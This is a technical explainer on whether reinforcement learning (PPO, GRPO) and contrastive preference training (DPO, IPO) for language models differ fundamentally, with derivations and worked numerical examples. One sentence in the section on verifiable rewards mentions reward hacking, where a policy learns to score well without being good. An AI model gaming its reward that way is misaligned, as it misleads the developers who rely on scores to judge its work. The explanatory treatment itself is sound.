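# Reinforcement learning and contrastive preference training: a fundamental difference or an implementation choice?

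## What the two kinds of training do, and what "fundamental" could mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) and contrastive preference training both adjust a language model's responses after its initial training on large amounts of text. In RL, the model generates responses to prompts, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable. Contrastive preference training starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls a loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) contrastive when its value comes from comparing examples rather than from each example separately. The main RL algorithms for language models are PPO (proximal policy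 optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), and the main contrastive method is DPO (direct preference optimization).

Researchers disagree about how deep the difference goes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as an "RL-free" algorithm. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO and classed it with PPO and DPO as "either direct or simplified RL techniques". These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because "RL" and "DPO" each cover several decisions that a developer can make separately.

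### From a pretrained model to a policy

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it predicts each next token of a very large collection of documents; for Llama 3, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, the collection held more than 15 trillion tokens. The finished model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole response:

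π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

Here x is the prompt and y is a response of T tokens, y₁ to y_T. The symbol π stands for the model's probability distribution over responses, which RL researchers call a policy. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training.

A pretrained model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about state governors, an international convention on plant varieties and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Developers usually begin this further training with supervised fine-tuning, which is also next-token prediction, but on example prompts with good responses. PPO, GRPO and DPO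 normally come after this, and they all need some judgement of which responses are better.

### Where judgements come from

One form of judgement is the preference pair, which consists of a better response, y⁺, and a worse one, y⁻. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The better response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline, while the worse one tells the student to say they were busy and adds that professors have to deal with it.

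A developer can use such pairs to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a score r(x, y). The usual starting point is a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. To connect scores with comparisons, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers y⁺ to y⁻ at

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

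A gap of 0 between the scores means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible under this formula. People often rank more than two responses at a time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which labellers typically rank four to nine responses to a prompt. Each ranking is then split into every possible pair, so a ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs.

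Some tasks can be scored without a learned judge. A verifiable reward is a score that a rule computes, such as 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct or a program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-R1's developers relied on such rules for the model's large-scale reasoning training. Wang and colleagues report that the developers deliberately avoided neural reward models in this training to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy learns to produce responses that score well without being good.

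### The KL-penalised objective

A reward model is reliable only for responses somewhat like those it was trained on. Developers therefore keep the policy close to a reference policy, π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over responses y sampled from π, of log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

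The standard objective asks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts x from the training set and responses y sampled from π, and β is a number, zero or greater, that sets the strength of the KL penalty. A response that is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the KL average. With β = 0.1 that costs about 0.07 of a point of reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it holds the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

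Generation picks discrete tokens, so a developer cannot simply differentiate the reward through the sampled text. PPO and GRPO instead sample rollouts, then adjust the probabilities of the tokens in them.

### How PPO and GRPO work

PPO also needs the advantage, which is how much better a rollout did than a baseline for its prompt. The baseline comes from a second network, the value network, which predicts the reward still to come from each point in the response. A round of training with a reward model goes as follows.

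1. Copy the current policy π and keep the copy as π_old.
2. Take a batch of prompts and sample rollouts from π_old.
3. Score each rollout with the reward model, and subtract the KL penalty token by token.
4. Compare these rewards with the value network's predictions to get an advantage A_t for each token.
5. Update π on the batch, usually several times, so as to increase the objective below, and train the value network to predict better.
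6. Return to step 1 and sample new rollouts.

The objective in step 5 is

J_PPO = E[ (1/T) Σ_t min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ) ],

where Σ_t is a sum over the tokens of a rollout and ρ_t is the probability of token t under π divided by its probability under π_old. The function clip replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε by the nearer end of that range. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage gets none once its probability has fallen by 20%. Clipping and the KL penalty therefore do different jobs. Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch of rollouts, and the KL penalty limits how far it drifts from the reference over the whole of training.

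The value network is typically about as large as the policy, so PPO with a reward model has to hold four models in memory. Shao and colleagues designed GRPO to do without the value network. It samples several rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

1. Copy the current policy π and keep the copy as π_old.
2. For each prompt in a batch, sample a group of G rollouts from π_old.
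3. Give each rollout a reward r_i, from a reward model or a rule.
4. Compute the advantage A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards), and assign it to every token of rollout i.
5. Update π, once or several times, so as to increase the objective below.
6. Return to step 1, refreshing π_ref from time to time if the design calls for it.

J_GRPO = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t { min( ρ_i,t A_i , clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_i,t } ]

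The sum Σ_i runs over the rollouts in the group, T_i is the length of rollout i, and ρ_i,t is the same probability ratio as in PPO. D_i,t estimates the KL divergence at one token. It equals u − log u − 1, where u is the token's probability under π_ref divided by its probability under π.

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

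GRPO in practice differs somewhat from its published form. For *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts per question and made a single update on each batch. π and π_old are then identical at the update, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. Common training software has also changed the averaging. According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), the standard version now averages over all the tokens in a group instead of averaging within each response first, which gives long responses more weight. The developers of Magistral and OLMo 3, two models that Wang and colleagues survey, dropped the KL term.

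### How DPO works

DPO follows from the KL-penalised objective by a change of variables that removes the separate reward model. What remains is a classification loss on preference pairs:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ(m) ]

m = β log [ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β log [ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ]

E now averages over a set of preference pairs. The margin m is β times the policy's gain in log-probability over the reference on the better response, minus the same quantity for the worse response. The original, offline procedure is short.

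1. Collect preference pairs, either by sampling two responses per prompt from the reference policy and asking people to choose, or by taking an existing dataset.
2. Start π as a copy of π_ref, and freeze π_ref.
3. For a batch of pairs, compute the probability of both responses under both models, and from these the margins.
4. Update π to reduce the loss.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on further batches, without generating any new text.

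Each update raises the log-probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, both with the weight βσ(−m), where m is the pair's margin. At the start the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and every weight is β/2. A pair that the policy orders correctly with a margin of 2 has a weight of about 0.12β, while a pair in the wrong order, with a margin of −2, has a weight of about 0.88β. The weighting matters because Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the model degenerate.

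The loss can also be used with newly sampled pairs. In online DPO, the developer samples responses from the current policy at every update, uses a reward model or a rule to pick a better and a worse one, and applies the same loss. A semi-online version samples new responses every s updates.

### What the names bundle together

These procedures differ in four choices: where the responses come from and how recent they are, where the judgement comes from, how much weight each response gets in the update, and what keeps the policy close to the reference model. The table gives the usual settings.

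| Method | Who wrote the responses, and when | Source of the judgement | Weight in the update | What holds the policy near the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | The reference policy, other models or people, before training | People, a model or a rule, before training | βσ(−m), positive for the better response and negative for the worse | The reference probabilities inside the margin |
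| Online DPO | The current policy, at every update | A reward model or a rule, during training | As in offline DPO | As in offline DPO |
| GRPO | The current policy, in groups, with new rollouts for each batch | A reward model or a rule, during training | The group-based advantage, times the probability ratio, until clipping applies | A separate KL term, which some versions omit |
| PPO | The current policy, with each batch often serving several updates | Usually a reward model, during training | The token's advantage from the value network, times the probability ratio, until clipping applies | A KL penalty inside the reward |

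Strictly speaking, responses are on-policy when they come from exactly the policy that is about to be updated. In PPO, this is true for the first update on a batch, but each further update moves the policy slightly away from the one that produced the responses. Wang and colleagues, like many others, still call the whole procedure on-policy.

The name of a method leaves many of these choices open. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, the pairs for DPO come from a correctness rule and the rewards for GRPO come from a trained model. DeepSeek-R1 later used GRPO with rules, and most DPO datasets record preferences instead of applying a rule. When GRPO is reported to beat DPO, the two runs may well have differed in all four columns of the table, and the loss may have had little to do with the result.

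### Four ways of being the same

Whether two training methods are "the same" depends on what one compares. The most abstract comparison is between their optima, that is, whether the same policy is best under both objectives. Rafailov and colleagues claim this holds for DPO and KL-penalised RL. But training would reach the optimum only with enough data and perfect optimisation, and real runs stop well short of it.

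We can also compare single updates, and say that two methods have the same gradient at one step if they move the parameters in the same direction given the same policy and responses. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) contains a theorem close to this for GRPO and DPO. With rewards of 0 or 1 and no clipping, both methods push along the difference between a good and a bad response, and they differ only in the positive weight on each difference. A different weight changes only the size of the step for one pair, but it can also change the direction over a batch of pairs.

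A more practical comparison is to train one copy of the model with each loss on the same stored set of responses and their judgements. Even if the two losses share an optimum, the resulting models may differ, because many policies fit a limited dataset about equally well, and the loss and the optimiser affect which of them training reaches.

The last comparison is between methods as people normally use them, for example DPO on a stored dataset against GRPO on fresh rollouts with a rule for correctness. Somebody with a fixed budget cares about this result, but it is the hardest to interpret because so many things vary at once. Two methods can also be the same in one sense and differ in another. They could make identical updates on any given batch and still produce very different models if one keeps reusing old responses while the other generates new ones.

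We can call a difference an implementation choice if a developer can change it in either method without changing anything else. We can call it fundamental if it remains after the developer has matched everything that both methods leave open, or if changing it turns one kind of method into the other. Online DPO is hard to classify because it combines DPO's loss with RL's sampling loop, and the answer depends on which of the two you think matters. There are three competing views on whether RL and contrastive preference training differ fundamentally.

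The first view is that the difference is an implementation choice, because PPO, GRPO and DPO all raise or lower the log-probability of responses by some coefficient and differ only in their settings. Shao and colleagues proposed an early version of this view, and Wang and colleagues treat the source of the data, the coefficient and the stabilising device as parts that can each be swapped out.

Other researchers think that sampling from the current policy is a fundamental difference, because it exposes the mistakes the policy makes now and may produce responses that no stored dataset contains. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies methods by where the responses come from and treats the form of the loss as secondary.

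On the third view, the fundamental difference is between methods that first learn a separate reward model and methods that fit the policy directly to the preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that for many tasks, learning to recognise a good response is easier than learning to produce one, so a reward model narrows the search for a good policy.

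## The argument that both methods have the same optimum

The best-known argument that RL and contrastive training are one method is Rafailov and colleagues' derivation of DPO. It starts from the KL-penalised objective J, which is also the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF usually means fitting a reward model to people's preferences and then running PPO or a similar algorithm. In this derivation, DPO and RLHF are two ways to reach the same policy. The mathematics is short and sound, and most of the disagreement is about its conditions.

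### From the objective to the DPO loss

Take a single prompt x and a fixed reward r. For this prompt the objective is

J = Σ_y π(y | x) · { r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] },

where the sum runs over every possible response. To find the best policy, start with the reference policy's probabilities, multiply each one by exp(r/β), and rescale them so that they add up to 1:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

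Z(x) is the normalising constant, which does the rescaling. To check that π* is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Putting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

J = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so J is highest when π = π*.

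RL researchers knew the formula for π* before DPO, but it is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over all responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ responses of exactly 50 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by putting the equation for r into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it disappears in the subtraction:

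P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( β log [ π*(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β log [ π*(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

The expression inside σ is the margin m, computed for the optimal policy. Developers fit a reward model by minimising −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]. Replacing the reward in this loss with β log(π/π_ref), where π is the policy being trained, gives the DPO loss. The language model then serves as the reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) as its implicit reward.

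Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO loses no generality by using rewards of the form β log(π/π_ref). Two rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Each family of such rewards contains one with Z(x) = 1 on every prompt, and that reward has this form. The derivation also extends from pairs to full rankings, using the Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry.

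### A case with two responses

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, the rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, and β = 0.5.

RLHF starts from the rewards. The formula multiplies A's reference probability of 0.5 by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, and leaves B's unchanged. Dividing both results by their sum gives A a probability of about 0.88 and B about 0.12. J is 0.72 for this policy, compared with 0.50 for the reference policy and 0.65 for a policy that always answers A.

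DPO works from comparisons and never needs the rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose A over B with probability σ(1), or 73% of the time. Over many such comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest when σ(m) is also 0.73, which means a margin of 1. The two reference probabilities are equal and drop out, so

0.5 · log [ π(A) / π(B) ] = 1.

A must therefore be e², or 7.39, times as probable as B, which again gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The policy gives A more often than people choose it because β is below 1. With β = 1, it would give A 73% of the time, as often as people choose it.

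### Fitting the reward first

The derivation above assumes that we know the reward or have enough comparisons to determine it. In practice, developers have a limited dataset, and an RLHF policy can only be as good as the reward model they fit to it. Swamy and colleagues prove that the equivalence still holds when the data is limited.

Let Π be the set of policies that a network can express, and R the set of reward functions that a reward model can express. Every policy also defines a score for each response, log π(y | x), and R(Π) is the set of all scores obtained in this way. Their simpler theorem has no reference policy. It sets β to 1 and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for the policy's entropy H(π), the average of −log π(y | x) over its own responses. With sums over the preference pairs in a dataset, define

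r̂ = the r in R that maximises Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

π̂ = the π in Π that maximises Σ log σ( log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) ).

The theorem is that if R = R(Π), then π̂ is also the policy in Π that maximises E[ r̂(x, y) ] + H(π). That is, if reward models and policies can express the same functions, then fitting a reward and optimising it gives the same policy as fitting the preferences directly. This holds because both fits maximise the same quantity over the same set of functions, so r̂ equals log π̂. The policy that maximises reward plus entropy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r̂), which equals π̂.

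Their theorem for DPO brings the reference policy back. It says that if R = R(Π), and Π contains the best-fitting policies, then

the policy that minimises L_DPO = the π in Π that maximises E[ r̂(x, y) ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Both theorems hold for a dataset of any size or quality, so if the labels are few or misleading, both procedures learn the same mistakes. The proofs assume for simplicity that each fit has a single best solution. A finite dataset usually allows many best solutions, because a response that appears in no pair can have almost any score. In that case, the claim is that both procedures have the same set of best solutions.

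Swamy and colleagues also describe the result in terms of projections. Projecting something onto a set means finding the closest member of the set, here measured by KL divergence. This divergence depends on direction. In the two-response example, it is 0.33 from the optimum to the reference policy and 0.43 in the other direction. Forward KL, KL(data ‖ model), averages over the data and is large when the model gives a low probability to something in the data. Reverse KL, KL(model ‖ target), averages over the model's own samples and is large when the model produces things that are improbable under the target.

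DPO projects the preference data onto the set of policies with forward KL. RLHF first projects the data onto the set of reward models, also with forward KL, and then projects the optimal policy π* for the resulting reward model onto the set of policies with reverse KL. This second projection is equivalent to maximising the earlier objective, β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), which minimises the reverse KL to π*. When the set of reward models matches the set of policies, π* is a policy that the network can express, so the second projection leaves it unchanged and RLHF reaches the same optimum as DPO.

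### Whether sampling adds information

If both methods have the same optimum, it is unclear why sampling from the policy should help. Swamy and colleagues make this worry more precise with the data-processing inequality from information theory. According to this inequality, anything computed from a dataset contains no more information about the dataset's source than the dataset itself does. In RLHF, the scores of new rollouts depend on people only through the preference dataset, so scoring more rollouts adds no new human judgements. Given the reward model, one could in principle compute the optimal policy without sampling at all.

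They also prove that sampling is redundant in self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) with a linear loss. SPIN treats an expert's example response as the better response and a fresh sample from the policy as the worse one. The fresh samples add a term to the update that averages zero, because a policy's probabilities always sum to 1. The average update is then identical to that of supervised fine-tuning on the expert's examples, which involves no sampling. This result needs no assumption about which functions the networks can express.

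The information argument applies only when the scores come from a model trained on the same preferences. A rule that checks a new answer or a person who labels a new response adds information, and so can a reward model that started from a larger pretrained model than the policy. Even data that adds no new information may save computation. Swamy and colleagues suggest this themselves, comparing it to a Sudoku puzzle, which gets easier as more squares are filled in even if the first few already determined the solution.

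### What each condition does

The theorems assume exact optimisation, and when real runs stop early, the two methods fall short in different ways. Any policy is the exact optimum of J for its own implicit reward. A DPO policy stopped early is therefore optimal for a reward that does not yet fit the preferences, while a PPO policy stopped early is not yet optimal for its reward, which may fit the preferences well. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, add that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, which they think explains why it overfits more easily than PPO. Swamy and colleagues tried to meet their theorems' conditions in experiments, but online DPO still beat offline DPO.

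An example shows why the function classes need to match. Suppose a policy network is so limited that it must give response A the same probability on two equally common prompts. The reference policy gives A and B 0.5 each, and β = 1. A's reward is higher by 3 on one prompt, and B's is higher by 1 on the other. A reward model that can distinguish the prompts learns both gaps. A's average reward is then higher by 1, so RL gives A a probability of 0.73. DPO fits how often people choose A, which is 95% on one prompt and 27% on the other, or 61% overall, so it gives A 0.61. If the reward model also had to score both prompts alike, it would learn a gap of 0.45, and RL would give A 0.61 too.

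Starting the reward model from a copy of the language model makes a rough match plausible but does not guarantee one. Swamy and colleagues also prove that when the reward model is limited to a smaller set of functions, RLHF returns the policy that best fits the preferences among those that are optimal for some reward in that set, as long as the policy network can express that policy.

Realisability means that the network can represent the policy given by the formula. The theorem for DPO requires this because the optimum is a product of the reference probabilities and exp(r̂), which a single network may be unable to represent. If it can't, RLHF selects the policy with the smallest reverse KL to the optimum, while DPO selects the policy with the lowest loss on the stored pairs, and these policies will usually differ.

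The Bradley–Terry model matters less to this argument than people often suppose, though it does restrict preferences strongly. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, both score gaps are 1. The gap between A and C must then be 2, which means people choose A over C 88% of the time. If the real figure is 80%, no set of scores fits, even though the order of the three responses is consistent. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this misfit by adding up the log-odds of the preferences around a triangle of responses, then averaging the square of the sum over many triangles. The result is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds, and a larger network cannot reduce it. Swamy and colleagues consider the model unreasonable for data pooled from many raters.

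But this problem affects both methods in the same way. A reward model and DPO fit scores to preferences with the same loss, so under the other conditions they learn the same imperfect scores and arrive at the same policy. The stronger claim that this policy is optimal for the reward behind people's choices is false, because no such reward exists.

### When everyone gives the same label

Unanimous labels for a pair cause a different problem for the equivalence. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry model fits the data perfectly only with an infinite score gap. The DPO loss on the pair is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.007 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10, and it never reaches a minimum. As the margin grows, A's probability approaches 1 whatever the value of β, although a larger β means the margin has to grow further first.

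Labels in a dataset can be unanimous even when people would disagree. The dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used has 170,000 conversations, each ending in a pair of responses with one preference label. Even if 27% of people would have chosen the other response in a pair, the observed agreement for that pair is 100%.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) identified this as a weakness of DPO. An exactly fitted reward model would have the same weakness, because it minimises the same loss and its score gap would also grow without bound, but developers do not fit reward models exactly. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues argued that the learned reward function regularises the problem in practice, and that removing it can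 leave DPO with a policy that always gives the same answer. RLHF is safer here because it does not meet the condition of exact optimisation.

Azar and colleagues proposed a more general objective. The policy maximises the average of Ψ(q), minus a KL penalty, where q is the probability that people prefer its response to a comparison response and Ψ is any function that never decreases. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), this objective has the same optimum as DPO if Ψ is the log-odds, log[q/(1 − q)], and the Bradley–Terry model holds. The log-odds is 2.2 at q = 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999, so near-certain preferences can overwhelm any KL penalty. If Ψ(q) is simply q, it can never exceed 1. This choice leads to identity preference optimisation (IPO), which has a squared loss:

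L_IPO = E[ ( log [ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − log [ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] − 1/(2β) )² ]

With β = 0.5, the target for the difference in log-ratios is 1, so in the two-response example IPO stops at a probability of 0.73 for A even if everyone prefers it. Like DPO, IPO is a contrastive loss on stored pairs, derived from a KL-penalised objective with a closed-form optimum. We can therefore blame DPO's problem on the combination of log-odds and unanimous labels, not on contrastive training itself. IPO does share one limitation with DPO. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, it controls the ratio between the two responses but not how far each one's probability moves from the reference.

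The same difficulty arises with verifiable rewards, where the two optima differ. Suppose A is correct and earns 1, while B is wrong and earns 0. With β = 0.5 and equal reference probabilities, the optimum of KL-penalised RL gives A a probability of 0.88. But A always wins in pairs labelled by the correctness rule, so DPO keeps pushing its probability towards 1. DPO's derivation assumes that preferences vary with the reward gap as Bradley–Terry predicts, and labels from a correctness rule do not. The gap between the optima shrinks as β falls. It vanishes in versions of GRPO without a KL term, because a policy that always answers correctly is then optimal for both methods.

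### Does a bad reference policy break the equivalence?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation of DPO hides a further assumption, that the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. Let δ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the other, and Δr the difference between their rewards. The formula for the optimum implies

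δ_π* = δ_ref + Δr/β.

The optimum therefore favours the preferred response only if δ_ref > −Δr/β. Yang and colleagues state as a theorem that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this inequality holds for every pair in the dataset.

We can test this condition with a reference policy that violates it. In this example, the reference gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.99, with β = 1 and a reward difference of 1. Then δ_ref is about −4.6, well below the required −1. RLHF multiplies the odds of the preferred response by e, which raises its probability to about 0.027, so even a perfectly optimised policy would produce the worse response 97% of the time. For DPO, people choose the preferred response 73% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, so the loss is lowest at a margin of 1. That margin also multiplies the odds by e, so the two methods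 give the same probability even though the reference violates the condition.

The theorem goes wrong by requiring a stronger condition than the derivation needs. For the Bradley–Terry model to predict that people prefer y⁺, the optimal policy only has to favour y⁺ more than the reference does, which is true whenever Δr is positive. Yang and colleagues state this weaker condition but then replace it with the requirement that δ_π* be positive, which the derivation never uses. They also accept that RLHF can favour the worse response, and call this the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. The problem they found therefore comes from the objective that DPO and RLHF share. Lowering β to 0.1 solves it for both methods in this example, because the optimum then gives the preferred response a probability of about 0.996.

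Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO can get stuck because its updates weaken as the margin grows. With β = 1, raising the preferred response's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 requires a margin of 4.6, and by then the factor σ(−m) in the update has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01. With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.46 is enough, and the factor is still 0.39. So the slowdown is severe mainly when β is large, which is also when the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference. If the labels were unanimous, DPO would move past the RLHF optimum, though slowly, and in this example that would favour the better response.

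Their warning about how to read the DPO loss is still useful. Wills and colleagues study what they call contextual preference accuracy, which is how often the probability of the preferred response relative to the other is higher under the policy than under the reference. They prove that this accuracy falls short of its best possible value by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. With an excess loss of 0.005, for example, the shortfall is at most 10 percentage points. But a policy with perfect accuracy on this measure may still be more likely to produce the worse response of a pair, and both responses may even be less likely than under the reference.

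However, a good policy may not need to always give the preferred response of a pair the higher probability. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so a careful answer of 300 tokens will usually be far less probable than a curt one of three tokens. This can be true even if the policy answers carefully almost every time, because the probability of answering carefully is spread over so many possible answers.

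Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation for developers who want the policy to rank the preferred response first. They add a constraint to the RLHF objective that favours such policies, then derive a new contrastive loss from the constrained objective. Since the constraint is part of the objective, a developer could also use it with RL.

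## The argument that both methods make the same update

Two methods can reach the same optimum through different updates. A more ambitious argument is that RL and contrastive training make the same individual updates. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue this for GRPO and DPO in *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*. They rewrite GRPO's update as a comparison between correct and incorrect rollouts, then show that GRPO works almost as well with two rollouts per prompt, the smallest group that allows a comparison, as with sixteen.

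### A common formula for the update

The idea that these methods share an update has a precedent from 2024. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues wrote the updates of six training methods in one form:

update = E[ (1/T) Σ_t c_t ∇ log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t−1) ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction to move the model's parameters so that the quantity after it rises fastest. Moving the parameters along ∇ log π for a token makes that token more probable. The coefficient c_t scales this change, and a negative coefficient makes the token less probable.

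| Method | Where the responses come from | Coefficient c_t |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A dataset of good responses | 1 |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | The model as it stood before this training | 1 if the answer is correct, 0 otherwise |
| Online rejection sampling fine-tuning | The current policy | 1 if the answer is correct, 0 otherwise |
| DPO | The model as it stood before this training | σ(−m) for the better response, −σ(−m) for the worse |
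| PPO | The current policy | A_t |
| GRPO | The current policy, in groups | A_i + β(π_ref/π − 1) |

The coefficients for PPO and GRPO assume one update per batch, so clipping never applies. The second part of GRPO's coefficient comes from its KL term. Shao and colleagues leave out DPO's factor β and compute the margin from each response's average log-probability per token, whereas the original DPO uses the total.

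Almost any method that makes some tokens more probable and others less probable fits this formula, because the coefficient can be any number. The formula also gives the same coefficient to both versions of rejection sampling fine-tuning, although they train on different responses. Shao and colleagues therefore treat the source of the data as a separate component. Wu and colleagues' claim is narrower and easier to check because it concerns two particular coefficients.

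### GRPO as a comparison between rollouts

Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1 and that GRPO makes one update per batch, with no KL term and no division by response length. Let g(y) = ∇ log π(y | x) be the gradient of the log-probability of a whole response y to prompt x. The update for one prompt is then the average of A_i · g(y_i) over the group, where A_i is the advantage of response y_i.

If a fraction p̂ of the group is correct, the mean reward is p̂ and the standard deviation is √(p̂(1 − p̂)). Every correct rollout has an advantage of √((1 − p̂)/p̂), and every incorrect one has an advantage of −√(p̂/(1 − p̂)). Adding up the two sets separately gives

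update = √(p̂(1 − p̂)) · (ḡ⁺ − ḡ⁻),

where ḡ⁺ is the average gradient of the correct rollouts and ḡ⁻ is the average gradient of the incorrect ones.

In the earlier group of eight rollouts with two correct, the advantages are +1.732 for correct rollouts and −0.577 for incorrect ones. The correct rollouts contribute 2 × 1.732 / 8 = 0.433 times ḡ⁺, and the incorrect ones contribute −6 × 0.577 / 8 = −0.433 times ḡ⁻, so the total update is 0.433(ḡ⁺ − ḡ⁻). The two groups have equal total weight, even though there are three times as many incorrect rollouts.

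This difference is also an average over pairs of one correct and one incorrect rollout. Two correct and six incorrect rollouts form 12 such pairs, and averaging g(y⁺) − g(y⁻) over them gives exactly ḡ⁺ − ḡ⁻. Each term is the direction of a DPO update on its pair. The theorem in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* uses the same calculation.

### Why the contrast lowers the noise

The revised version of *It Takes Two*, from January 2026, uses the idea of a control variate to explain why subtracting the incorrect rollouts helps. A control variate is a second noisy quantity that a statistician subtracts from the first because their errors tend to go the same way and partly cancel. Subtracting c times g⁻ from g⁺ gives a variance of

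Var(g⁺ − c g⁻) = Var(g⁺) + c² Var(g⁻) − 2c Cov(g⁺, g⁻).

With the best choice of c, the variance falls to (1 − ρ²) Var(g⁺), where ρ is the correlation between the two gradients. A correlation of 0.8 would remove 64% of the variance. GRPO always subtracts with c = 1, so if g⁺ and g⁻ have equal variances, the subtraction reduces the variance only if the correlation exceeds 0.5.

There is good reason to doubt Wu and colleagues' assumption that the covariance is positive. GRPO samples the rollouts for a prompt independently. For a given prompt and policy, a correct rollout's deviation from the average correct rollout is therefore independent of an incorrect rollout's deviation from the average incorrect rollout, so the covariance is zero. Shared formatting or opening phrases do not change this, because they are part of the averages. Only differences between prompts could produce a covariance.

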